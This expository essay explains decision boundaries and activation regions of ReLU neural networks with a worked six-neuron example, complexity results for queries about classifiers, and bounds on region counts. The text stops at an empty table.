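# Enumerating the decision boundaries of neural networks: what a complete list would predict and why it cannot be made for large models

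## What a decision boundary is, with a six-neuron network worked by hand

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and returns one answer from a fixed list. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one to another. If a spam filter uses only two measurements of each email, we can draw its boundary on a sheet of paper. Each point on the sheet stands for a possible email, and the boundary is the line between the points the filter calls spam and the rest. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of at least a million dimensions, where the boundary is just as definite but impossible to draw.

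Anyone who knew a classifier's entire decision boundary, and the answer on each side of it, could predict what the classifier returns for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. For one very common kind of neural network, the boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces, each with an exact formula that follows from the network's weights. Networks of practical size have far too many pieces to write out, but a network of six neurons has few enough to find by hand.

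### From weighted sums to an answer

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. The most convenient activation function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The output layer usually computes its weighted sums without ReLU.

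The weighted sums of one layer form an affine map, which multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector. Two affine maps in a row make another affine map. If one layer computes 2x + 1 and the next multiplies the result by 3 and adds 4, the pair computes 6x + 7, which a single layer could compute. A network therefore needs an activation function that is not affine. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) explains that without one, a network of any depth is no more expressive than a linear regression. The paper also repeats the machine-learning folklore that ReLU is "nonlinear enough, but no more than necessary". This limited nonlinearity makes exact boundaries possible.

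The network outputs one or more numbers, which a rule must convert into an answer. With two possible answers, one output and a threshold are enough. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, define the decision regions of such a network as the set of inputs whose output is below a threshold t and the set whose output is above it. With more possible answers, the network has one output per class, called a score, and the answer is the class with the highest score. Many classifiers end with a softmax, a function that converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the answer.

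A boundary between two classes must then be a place where their scores tie. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of all such ties, but this includes ties that don't affect the answer. If a photograph scores 9 for cat and 2 each for dog and fox, then dog and fox tie, but the answer is "cat" for nearby photographs too. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, therefore also require the tied scores to be the highest. They prove that one can ignore this condition when measuring the distance from an input to the nearest change of answer. Along a straight line from a photograph that the network labels "cat", the first tie involving "cat" must be for first place, because "cat" scores higher than every other class until then.

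### Why each region has a single affine map

A hyperplane is a flat set that divides a space in two, such as a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a plane in three dimensions. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has one, made up of the inputs where its weighted sum is zero. The neuron is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other.

An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons in the network are on and which are off for that input. All the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Throughout a region, a neuron that is off outputs zero, and a neuron that is on outputs its sum unchanged. Each layer is therefore an affine map within the region, and composing these maps gives a single affine map for the whole network.

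The formula for two hidden layers shows the pattern for any depth. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and biases of the first hidden layer, W₂ and b₂ those of the second, and let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. For every input x in the region, the values h that leave the last hidden layer are

h = D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) = Ax + c,

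with A = D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c = D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂). The matrix A and the vector c depend on the pattern and on nothing else about x. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, give the general version, which also covers other activation functions made of straight segments, such as the absolute value and "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers where plain ReLU would erase them.

Once the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, the condition for each neuron to be on or off is a linear inequality in the input. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) counts one inequality per hidden neuron and concludes that every region is a convex polyhedron, a solid with flat sides and no dents.

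A neuron in a later layer also has a single hyperplane, but it lies in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Its counterpart in the input space is straight within each region formed by the earlier layers and can bend only where it crosses a border between those regions. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, drew this for a small network trained to separate a disc from the ring around it. The eight neurons of the first hidden layer have straight lines. The lines of the second layer bend only where they cross first-layer lines, and by the output layer the lines have enough bends to close into a rough circle.

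Many conceivable patterns never occur. Sattelberg and colleagues give the example of a network whose two neurons compute x + y + 1 and x + y before ReLU. Two neurons could have up to four patterns, but no input makes x + y positive and x + y + 1 negative, so only three occur.

### Pulling the last hyperplane back to the input

The output layer of a two-answer classifier computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations h, w·h + b, and compares it with a threshold t. In the space of those activations, the answer therefore changes at a single hyperplane, where w·h + b = t. The decision boundary in input space is the set of inputs that the hidden layers map onto this hyperplane, so any complexity in its shape comes from those layers.

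Humayun and colleagues prove how this goes in their Theorem 1. Take one region and substitute its own affine map for h. The equation becomes w·(Ax + c) + b = t, which is a linear equation in the input, and its solutions ordinarily form a hyperplane in input space. Most of that hyperplane may lie outside the region, where this A and c do not apply, so keep only the part inside. Do the same for every region. The decision boundary is the union of the parts that survive:

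boundary = union, over all regions R, of { x in R : w·(A_R x + c_R) + b = t }.

The pieces fit together because the network's output is continuous, with kinks at the region borders but no jumps. The same argument works for several classes if the difference between two classes' scores replaces the single output. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) states as a theorem that the set of inputs where any two classes tie is a finite collection of flat-sided pieces that meet along shared faces.

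### Six neurons, seven patterns

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to check all of this on paper. It has two inputs (x and y), two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. All biases are zero, and hᵢ denotes the output of hidden neuron i.

- Before ReLU, neurons 1, 2 and 3 compute x, y and −y.
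- Neurons 4, 5 and 6 compute −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂ and h₃.
- The output is h₄ − h₅ + h₆.

For the input (2, 3), the first layer gives 2, 3 and 0. Neuron 4 then computes −2 + 3 − 0 = 1, neuron 5 passes on the 3, neuron 6 passes on the 0, and the network's output is 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. Neurons 1, 2, 4 and 5 are on, so the activation pattern is 110110.

In general h₂ − h₃ is always equal to y, whatever the sign of y, and this lets one simplify the whole network to

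f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

Six neurons could have 2⁶ = 64 on/off patterns. But neuron 5 is on exactly when neuron 2 is, and neuron 6 exactly when neuron 3 is. Neurons 2 and 3 can never be on together, since y and −y cannot both be positive. That leaves two states for neuron 1, three for the pair 2 and 3, and two for neuron 4, or 12 combinations. Neuron 4 is on only if y is positive and larger than x, which rules out five of the 12 and leaves seven patterns.

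Stargalla and colleagues don't define a decision rule for their network, so we add one here. The network rejects an input if f is below −1 and accepts it otherwise. For each of the seven regions, the table lists the solutions of f = −1 that lie inside that region.

| Pattern | Inputs | Output f | Solution of f = −1 | Piece of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 | none | none |
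| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y | y = 1 | none: the line misses the region |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y | y = 1 | none: the line misses the region |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y | y = 1 | y = 1 with x ≥ 1 |
| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x | x = 1 | x = 1 with y > 1 |

The boundary is an L-shape with its corner at (1, 1), one arm running up and the other running right. The rule rejects an input exactly when x and y are both greater than 1. In the three-dimensional space of h₄, h₅ and h₆, the boundary is the plane h₄ − h₅ + h₆ = −1, which has no corner. The corner appears at (1, 1) because the boundary crosses the diagonal y = x there, and neuron 4 switches along that diagonal.

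### Region borders are not decision boundaries

The diagonal is a region border, a place where some neuron switches on or off. The example shows that such borders need have little to do with the decision boundary, though the two are easy to confuse.

On the path from (3, 2) to (2, 3), neuron 4 turns on at the diagonal, but the output is −2 at both ends and the rule rejects both inputs. On the path from (0.9, 3) to (1.1, 3), no neuron switches and the pattern stays 110110, yet the answer changes from accept to reject. Some borders do not even change the formula. Neuron 1 switches at the line x = 0, but below the horizontal axis the output is −y on both sides of that line, so the outputs there do not reveal the border. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* makes the general point that the same linear function may continue into a neighbouring region with a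 different pattern.

To get the decision boundaries from a list of region borders, one also needs the affine map of each region and must check whether the pulled-back hyperplane passes through that region. In the example, it misses three of the five regions that have nonzero area. The regions depend only on the hidden layers, so changing the threshold does not change them. If the rule rejected outputs below −2, the seven regions would be the same and the corner of the L would move along the diagonal to (2, 2).

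If the rule rejected every output below 0, the set where the output equals the threshold would include the whole quadrant where x ≤ 0 and y > 0, because the output there is constantly zero. That set would then have an area, but the answer would still change only along the positive halves of the two axes. The proof in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* allows for this case. It is rare, because a region with constant output can cause it at only one threshold, and a network has finitely many regions.

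Flat pieces also make distances easy to compute. Within a region, the distance from an input to the pulled-back hyperplane is the gap between output and threshold, divided by the length of the region's weight vector. This is the exact distance to the piece of boundary inside the region if the perpendicular from the input lands inside that region, and a lower bound otherwise. From (3, 2) the formula correctly gives 1, since the nearest boundary point is (3, 1). From (0.5, 0.6) it gives 0.5, which is too small. The perpendicular lands at (1, 0.6), across the diagonal, where the region's formula for the output no longer holds and the output is only −0.6. The nearest boundary point is the corner (1, 1), about 0.64 away. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* states that the formula is exact without including this condition.

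### Seven regions, or five, or four, or three

The number of regions in the six-neuron network depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions in the literature and matched 22 papers to the ones they use. The six definitions give four different counts for this network.

Counting every activation pattern that occurs gives 7 regions. Two of these are half-lines along the horizontal axis. They exist because a sum of exactly zero counts as off, so neurons 2 and 3 are both off at y = 0. Fang and Serra, who are interested in optimisation, let a neuron at exactly zero count as either on or off. Discarding the half-lines leaves the 5 regions that have area. Some authors call these the activation regions without further comment. This is the sensible count for listing a decision boundary, since any boundary point on a half-line also lies on the edge of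 a neighbouring region.

The other four definitions depend only on the function the network computes, not on its neurons. Here that function has three formulas: 0, −y and −x. The formula −y holds on the entire lower half of the plane and on the wedge between the positive horizontal axis and the diagonal. Together these form a connected area that is not convex. If regions must be convex, this area has to be cut in two, for example along the lower half of the vertical axis, which brings the count to 4. If regions only have to be connected, the count is 3.

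The three remaining definitions (open connected, closed connected, and not necessarily connected) all give 3 here, but they can differ. Stargalla and colleagues describe another function of two inputs for which the counts are 9, 8 and 7. They also show that the six counts always come in the same order, with activation patterns giving the largest.

Counting activation regions can give a different number from counting regions of the function. If we add a seventh neuron to the first layer that computes x − 5 and give it an outgoing weight of zero, the function and its decisions do not change. But the line x = 5 becomes a region border, so the number of activation regions goes up, while a count based on the function stays the same. Such distinctions have led to errors in published work. Stargalla and colleagues point out that Wang's 2022 algorithm does not in general produce the kind of region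 Wang says it counts, and they describe a small change that would make it count open connected regions correctly.

### Smooth activation functions

Networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which Fang and Serra associate mostly with generative models, do not divide the input space into regions with one affine map each, and their decision boundaries are generally curved. If the activation function is a polynomial, the boundary can still be described exactly, but not as a list of flat pieces. Alexandr and colleagues describe it as the solutions of polynomial equations at which the tied scores are the highest.

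## What a complete list of boundaries would let us predict

A complete list of boundaries would help answer questions about many inputs at once, such as whether any photograph in a given set is classified as "dog". For a single input, running the network once is enough, and it is faster than searching the list for the region that contains the input.

The argument for enumeration, which means computing the full list of activation regions and with it every piece of the decision boundary, has four premises:

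1. The decision boundary of a ReLU classifier consists of finitely many flat pieces, and the weights determine all of them.
2. Much of what people want to know about a classifier concerns every input in some set.
3. Given the list, anyone can answer such a question with a small calculation for each piece.
4. Nobody has a method that answers such questions quickly from the weights of every network.

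If all four premises hold, a complete list would let us answer questions that we cannot answer by running the network on examples. Humayun and colleagues' theorem establishes the first premise, and the second is hard to dispute. The third is only partly true, and the fourth has good support from complexity theory.

### Questions about every input

The six-neuron network shows how one would use a list. It rejects an input exactly when x and y are both greater than 1, so its boundary is two half-lines that meet at (1, 1).

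The network accepts every input for which x + y is at most 1.5. Both half-lines lie where x + y is at least 2, so no boundary passes through this region. The region is connected and the network accepts one point in it, (0, 0), so it accepts every point in it. Testing a million inputs without finding a rejection would have made this likely but would not have proved it.

The distance from an input to the nearest point where the network's answer changes is the smaller of its distances to the two half-lines. Comparing areas gives the share of inputs the network rejects, which is a quarter in the square where x and y both run from 0 to 2.

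Other questions have the same form. One, from *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012), is whether two classifiers give the same answer on every input, which matters to anyone who wants to replace one model with another. Trying every input is often infeasible, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. Another question is whether a feature is redundant. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) in effect define a feature as globally redundant if changing it never changes the answer, whatever the other features are. This means that changing that feature alone never crosses the decision boundary. They suggest gender and age as features that ought to be redundant.

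### The same questions for decision diagrams and for networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for different kinds of classifier, where every feature and every output is 0 or 1. In its example, a journal lets a machine reject papers, and an author asks for an explanation. The author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance, that the paper's length and font size were enough for rejection regardless of its content, or that the journal accepts only one in 20 of the papers that never cite it.

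Each of these explanations answers a query with an exact definition:

- **Minimum change:** is there an input that differs from the given one in at most k features and gets the other answer?
- **Sufficient reason:** is there a set of at most k features whose values fix the answer, whatever values the others take?
- **Counting completions:** if some features have fixed values and the others are open, how many ways of filling in the open ones lead to acceptance?

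The minimum change for an input is the smallest number of features that must change to flip the classifier's decision, which is the input's distance to the decision boundary. Counting completions means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest the classifier accepts. When no features are fixed, dividing this count by the number of possible inputs gives the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts.

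One kind of classifier in their comparison is the free binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes/no tests in which no path tests the same feature twice. Tucci (2018), in *Binary Decision Diagrams are a Subset of Bayesian Nets*, draws one for a rule with three features: accept if x₁ or x₂ is 1 and x₃ is also 1. A full decision tree for this rule would need seven tests and eight endpoints. Many of its branches are duplicates, and merging them leaves three tests:

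- Test A looks at x₁. If it is 1, go to test C, otherwise to test B.
- Test B looks at x₂. If it is 1, go to test C, otherwise reject.
- Test C looks at x₃. If it is 1, accept, otherwise reject.

We can count the accepted inputs by working up from the bottom. From C, half of the possible inputs lead to acceptance. From B, half go to C and the rest are rejected, so a quarter are accepted. From A, half go to C and half to B, so the accepted share is ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8, or three of the eight inputs. Multiplying the halves is valid only because no path tests a feature twice.

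The same procedure finds the minimum number of changes needed to reverse a decision. Take the input (0, 0, 0), which the rule rejects. From C, reaching acceptance takes one change. From B it takes two, since x₂ must change as well. At A, one can leave x₁ alone and make the two changes needed from B, or change x₁ and make the one needed from C. Both options take two changes in total, so the minimum is two.

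Both calculations visit each test once, so they take polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the diagram's size. For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues prove that minimum change is NP-complete and counting completions is #P-complete. NP-complete problems are yes/no search problems for which nobody has found, or expects to find, an algorithm that is fast on every case, and #P-complete problems are their counterparts for counting. The results also cover the perceptron, a network without hidden layers, and checking whether a proposed set of features is a sufficient reason.

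| Query | Free binary decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both. In every row, the problem is at least as hard for the network as for the other two models, which supports the fourth premise. These results describe the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues say that a finer analysis would be needed to tell how hard the problems are for a class of models in practice.

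The table also weakens the third premise. A perceptron's decision boundary is a single hyperplane, so its complete list has one entry. Counting the inputs on one side of that hyperplane is nevertheless #P-complete, because it includes the problem of counting how many selections from a set of items stay under a weight limit. Barceló and colleagues show that one can compute a perceptron's count efficiently if the weights are small whole numbers, and can always approximate it efficiently. Under standard assumptions, neither holds for ReLU networks in general. Still, it is easier to get distances and yes/no answers from a list of boundaries than to get the share of inputs on each side.

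Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains NP-complete even for a decision diagram. Questions about all inputs are sometimes easier than questions about one. Bassan and colleagues looked for the smallest set of features that fixes the answer for every input. For decision trees, this takes polynomial time, while the same problem for a single input is NP-complete. The every-input problem is also easier for neural networks, but it is harder for linear models. They also prove that the classifier as a whole has only one minimal set, whereas a single input can have exponentially many. Their proofs use yes/no features, but they report that many of the results carry over to real-valued ones.

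In the table, "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the diagram, which can be exponentially larger than the network it came from. Turning a network into a diagram therefore moves the hard computation from answering the questions to building the diagram.

### Weights and borders carry nearly the same information

The list contains no more information than the weights, because the weights determine it, even though it lets us answer many more questions. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proved that the reverse is nearly true: for many networks, the region borders determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the weights and biases of every hidden layer.

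A first-layer neuron's border is a hyperplane, and its equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. A later neuron's border can bend only where it crosses an earlier neuron's border, and Rolnick and Körding prove that it bends at every such crossing. So when two borders cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. If the two neurons are in consecutive layers, the size of the bend gives the weight between them, because it depends on how much the later neuron's sum changes when the earlier neuron switches off.

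Two ambiguities always remain, but they don't matter for prediction. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the function, and neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

The theorem requires the network to be fully connected and to compute different affine maps on neighbouring regions. The six-neuron network fails the second condition at the lower half of the line x = 0. The borders of any two connected neurons must also cross somewhere. If a neuron is always off when a neuron feeding into it is on, the weight between them has no effect on the output, and no set of borders could reveal it. Rolnick and Körding point out that choosing weights at random has a real chance of producing a network with extra ambiguities. The theorem also allows exceptions among networks that meet the conditions,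 but a random choice of weights would produce one with probability zero.

They also tested the idea without a list, by querying networks and locating borders from the outputs. They recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two to four layers, some of them trained on images of handwritten digits. In the second layer of two-layer networks, the method sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights, as the theory predicts.

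Region borders alone don't determine the output layer, but an enumeration that also records each region's affine map generally does. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys and extends work from 2025 and 2026 that recovers weights even from a network's predicted labels, without its scores.

The list and the weights contain almost the same information in different forms, like a phone book sorted by name and one sorted by number. Enumerating the boundaries would be worth the effort only for questions that are easier to answer from the list than from the weights.

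### Boundaries as explanations

*How to Explain Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger claim, that explaining a classifier is equivalent to finding its decision boundary. The paper requires an explanation to be complete, meaning it agrees with the classifier on the whole input space, and explicit, meaning it is a written formula rather than a set of scores for one input at a time. Many popular methods aren't complete because they fit a simpler model to a sample of the classifier's answers. Two classifiers can agree on every point in a sample and still have very different boundaries between those points. A full decision boundary, with the answer on each side, meets both requirements.

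Their paper also contains much of the case against this view. By their definition any function is a complete explanation of itself, so they add a loose notion of a "human-friendly" explanation, one built from elementary functions. They concede that a boundary made of many hyperplanes is "still not conducive to further use and understanding". Visiting every activation pattern would take too much computation, so their algorithm visits only the patterns that training examples produce. In a ReLU network, the boundary it finds is exact within the regions corresponding to those patterns and missing elsewhere. Their method therefore also depends on a sample, which they criticize in other methods.

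### Predicting without understanding

One objection is that a list too long to read explains nothing. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that researchers already have a complete description of any trained network in its weights and elementary operations, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They think understanding requires a compact description, at least for people as they are now. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go.

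A complete list can help us understand a model if it is short and has a pattern. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives a small example that predicts university admissions from four yes/no facts: work experience, good grades, a passed entrance exam, and whether the person is applying for the first time. The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies together the evidence from each fact, rather than a neural network. The paper prints the classifier's answer for all 16 combinations, six of which it admits. It admits anyone with both work experience and good grades, and anyone with just one of these who is also a first-time applicant and passed the exam. That rule is easier to grasp than the table, and much easier than the eight error rates the classifier uses.

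We are less likely to find such a sentence for a large network. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that nobody could readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, below about 100,000 parameters, and that the compressed versions were no easier for people to understand. They argue that much of what such a network has learned is arbitrary detail about the world, which no summary could preserve.

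Defenders of enumeration can reply that nobody has to read the list. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, separate forms of knowledge that people can read and write from forms that a computer builds once and queries many times. They note that the most powerful forms for querying are unsuitable for people to interpret directly. A programmer could still use such a form to answer questions about distances or forbidden answers.

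I think this reply succeeds for prediction and concedes the point about understanding.

Someone with a queryable list could answer any question they were given, but they would still have to know which questions to ask. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure of interpretability is the right one.

The reply also has a limit even for prediction. Darwiche and Marquis rank their forms by size, and a plain list of every accepted input is the largest in the main sequence, though also one of the easiest to query. They also cite a classical result that no scheme can turn every logical formula into a reasonably small form that answers a basic kind of question quickly, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. Barceló and colleagues show how to convert any formula into a ReLU network of comparable size, so the same limit applies to networks. If the assumption holds,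 every form that is fast to query must be enormous for some networks.

### Which inputs occur, and which answers are right

A list of boundaries covers all conceivable inputs equally, including the many that may never occur. Barceló and colleagues note that a count of completions is a probability only if the open features are independent and each value is equally likely. For example, the admissions classifier admits six of 16 conceivable applicants, or 37.5%. But Shih and colleagues specify how common each fact is among applicants who belong in each class, and multiplying out their figures gives an admission rate of about 29.7%.

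The list does not include how often each kind of input occurs, but someone who has those frequencies from another source can still use the list by weighting its regions. Some questions can be answered without the frequencies. If no input in a set gets a forbidden answer, then no input from that set will get it in practice. Finding an input that does get the forbidden answer is less conclusive, because that input may never occur.

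A boundary also doesn't show where it ought to be. We can still check the list against some standards by writing them as rules, such as the rule that a favourable fact should never hurt an applicant. Shih and colleagues' admissions classifier satisfies this rule. They cite a method for checking it on an ordered decision diagram, in which every path tests the features in the same order. The check takes time proportional to the square of the diagram's size.

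No one can write down a comparable rule for which photographs show a cat, so people have to check those answers against labelled examples or human opinion. Even in the admissions example, the 16 answers do not determine how often the classifier is wrong. It misclassifies about 2.7% of applicants at the rates Shih and colleagues assume, but the error rate could be much higher in a different population, even though all 16 answers would be the same.

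## How many regions a network can have and how many it usually has

The length of a complete list depends on the number of activation regions. In a classifier with two answers, each region contains at most one flat piece of the decision boundary, so there are at most as many pieces as regions. N neurons have 2^N conceivable on/off patterns, but how many can occur depends on the number of inputs and on how the neurons are arranged in layers. Deep networks can have enormous numbers of regions even with one or two inputs, but networks with random or trained weights usually have far fewer than the maximum.

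### One layer

Counting the regions of a network with a single hidden layer is a classical problem in geometry. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) describes it as counting the regions that n hyperplanes split a space into.

With two inputs, each neuron's hyperplane is a line. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the fifth line crosses at most four others. These crossings divide it into at most five segments, each of which splits one existing region in two. Likewise, the first line adds one region, the second adds at most two, and so on. The plane starts as one region, so five lines give at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 16 regions. Five neurons have 32 conceivable patterns, so at least half of them never occur.

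The argument also works in higher dimensions. A new hyperplane adds one region for each piece into which the earlier hyperplanes cut it, and counting those pieces is the same problem with one dimension fewer. The result is a formula that Zaslavsky published in 1975 and that Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, restate for neural networks. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes produce at most

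C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For five lines in a plane this is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16.

If there are at least as many dimensions as hyperplanes, the sum equals 2ⁿ. For example, three planes at right angles cut ordinary space into eight parts, one for each on/off pattern of three neurons. If there are many more hyperplanes than dimensions, the sum is close to nᵈ/d!, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

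Lines divide the plane into the maximum number of regions if no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. This condition, called general position, has a counterpart in every dimension. Random weights and biases put the hyperplanes in general position with probability one, so an untrained one-layer network has the maximum number of regions.

Fang and Serra give an example with five neurons and two inputs that has 12 regions inside the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If no three lines meet at a point, the number of regions in a square is one plus the number of lines that pass through it plus the number of crossings inside it. So if all five lines pass through the unit square, six of the ten possible crossings lie inside it.

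The first layer of the six-neuron network produces fewer regions than the maximum for another reason. Two of its three neurons switch along the same line, so the layer produces four regions instead of the seven that three lines in general position would produce.

The structure of convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, also limits the number of regions. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. For an image of two pixels with three neurons per pixel, the six lines are three vertical and three horizontal, which make a grid of 16 regions, while six lines in general position would make 22. Xiong and colleagues derive the exact maximum for one convolutional layer and show that it is much smaller than Zaslavsky's formula allows. The average number of regions over random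 weights equals this maximum, as in an ordinary layer.

### How folding multiplies regions

A second layer can do much more than add lines. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a network whose single input x lies between 0 and 1. Its first layer has four neurons, and a weighted sum of their outputs gives a zigzag function F. F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.25, falls to 0 at x = 0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0.9, and falls to 0 at x = 1.

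The inputs 0.125, 0.375, 0.7 and 0.95 all give F = 0.5. The next layer receives only F, so the rest of the network treats these four inputs identically. The first layer has in effect folded the interval into four parts and stretched each part to full length. Anything the later layers do to the folded interval appears four times in the original, just as one cut through folded paper leaves several cuts when the paper is opened.

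If the second layer applies the same function again, the result has 16 straight pieces, and L layers give 4^L. Each piece either rises from 0 to 1 or falls from 1 to 0, so a classifier that accepts an input when the final value is above 0.5 changes its answer once on every piece. With ten layers, or 40 neurons, its decision boundary consists of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 separate points. A single layer of 40 neurons with one input has at most 41 regions.

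The idea of folding comes from *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014). Folding a sheet along both axes, for example, stacks its four quadrants. When a layer has several inputs, its neurons form one group per input, and each group folds one input direction. The lecture notes *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) describe the result as a grid of regions, each of which the layer maps onto the same unit cube.

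Repeating this step in every hidden layer but the last gives a lower bound on the maximum. For n₀ inputs and hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, none narrower than the input, some choice of weights produces at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L,0) + … + C(n_L,n₀)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

In a network with two inputs and three layers of eight neurons, the first layer uses four neurons to fold each input, which divides the input space into a 4 × 4 grid. The second layer divides each of those 16 cells in the same way, making 256 cells that all map onto one square. The last layer draws eight lines across that square and cuts it into 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 regions. Each of the 256 cells contains a copy of these regions, so the total is 256 × 37 = 9,472. A single layer of 24 neurons produces at most 1 + 24 + 276 = 301 regions.

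Huchette and colleagues report that Serra and co-authors improved the construction in 2018 to get n + 1 straight pieces from n neurons, instead of the n pieces from the 2014 method. For three layers of eight neurons, this raises the guaranteed number of regions to 25 × 25 × 37 = 23,125.

There are also upper bounds on the number of regions. If every layer split each existing region into 37, the network would have 37³ = 50,653 regions. It cannot reach this number because of what Serra and co-authors call the bottleneck effect. Where only one neuron in a layer is on, the layer's output varies along a single line, which the eight neurons in the next layer can cut into at most nine pieces. Where every neuron in a layer is off, the layer's output is constant, so later layers cannot divide that region. Huchette and colleagues note that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the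 layer unchanged, prevent this effect.

### Random weights

The folding constructions need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) illustrate this with an earlier design by Telgarsky that uses 3n + 4 neurons to produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

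When a network's initial weights are random, the average number of regions along a straight segment through input space is proportional to the number of neurons, N, times the segment's length. A new region begins wherever the weighted sum of some neuron's inputs crosses the level set by its bias. A neuron switches many times only if its sum repeatedly crosses that level. With random weights of ordinary size, the sum changes too slowly to make many large swings. It could make many small ones, but a random bias is unlikely to set the level within the narrow range they cover. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of switches per unit of length, whichever layer it is in.

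This result contradicts the natural guess that each new layer multiplies the number of regions. The proof assumes that the weights and biases come from continuous distributions, and that each bias remains random even when all the other parameters are known. To get a count proportional to N, the proof also requires that the neurons' sums have moderate slopes on average and that the biases not cluster too tightly around any value. Hanin and Rolnick show that ordinary initialization methods meet these conditions in sufficiently wide networks.

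Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the upper bound to any number of inputs d. In any sufficiently large cube, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)ᵈ / d! if N is at least d, and 2^N if N is at most d.

The constant T depends on how steep the sums are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula, although it can affect T. In networks whose layers all have the same width, the limit on the slopes depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is small for wide networks. The theorem also requires that no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. Hanin and Rolnick believed a similar result holds for convolutional networks but had not checked the details.

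The theorem concerns regions per unit of volume. The estimate for the total over the whole input space rests on a less formal argument. Neurons in every layer produce borders with about the same typical slope, so a neuron in a late layer should add about as many regions as one in the first. A deep network should then have about as many regions on average as a single layer with the same number of neurons, roughly Nᵈ/d! for N neurons and d input dimensions. In two dimensions this is N²/2, or 288 for 24 neurons.

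| 24 neurons on two inputs | Number of regions |
|---|---|
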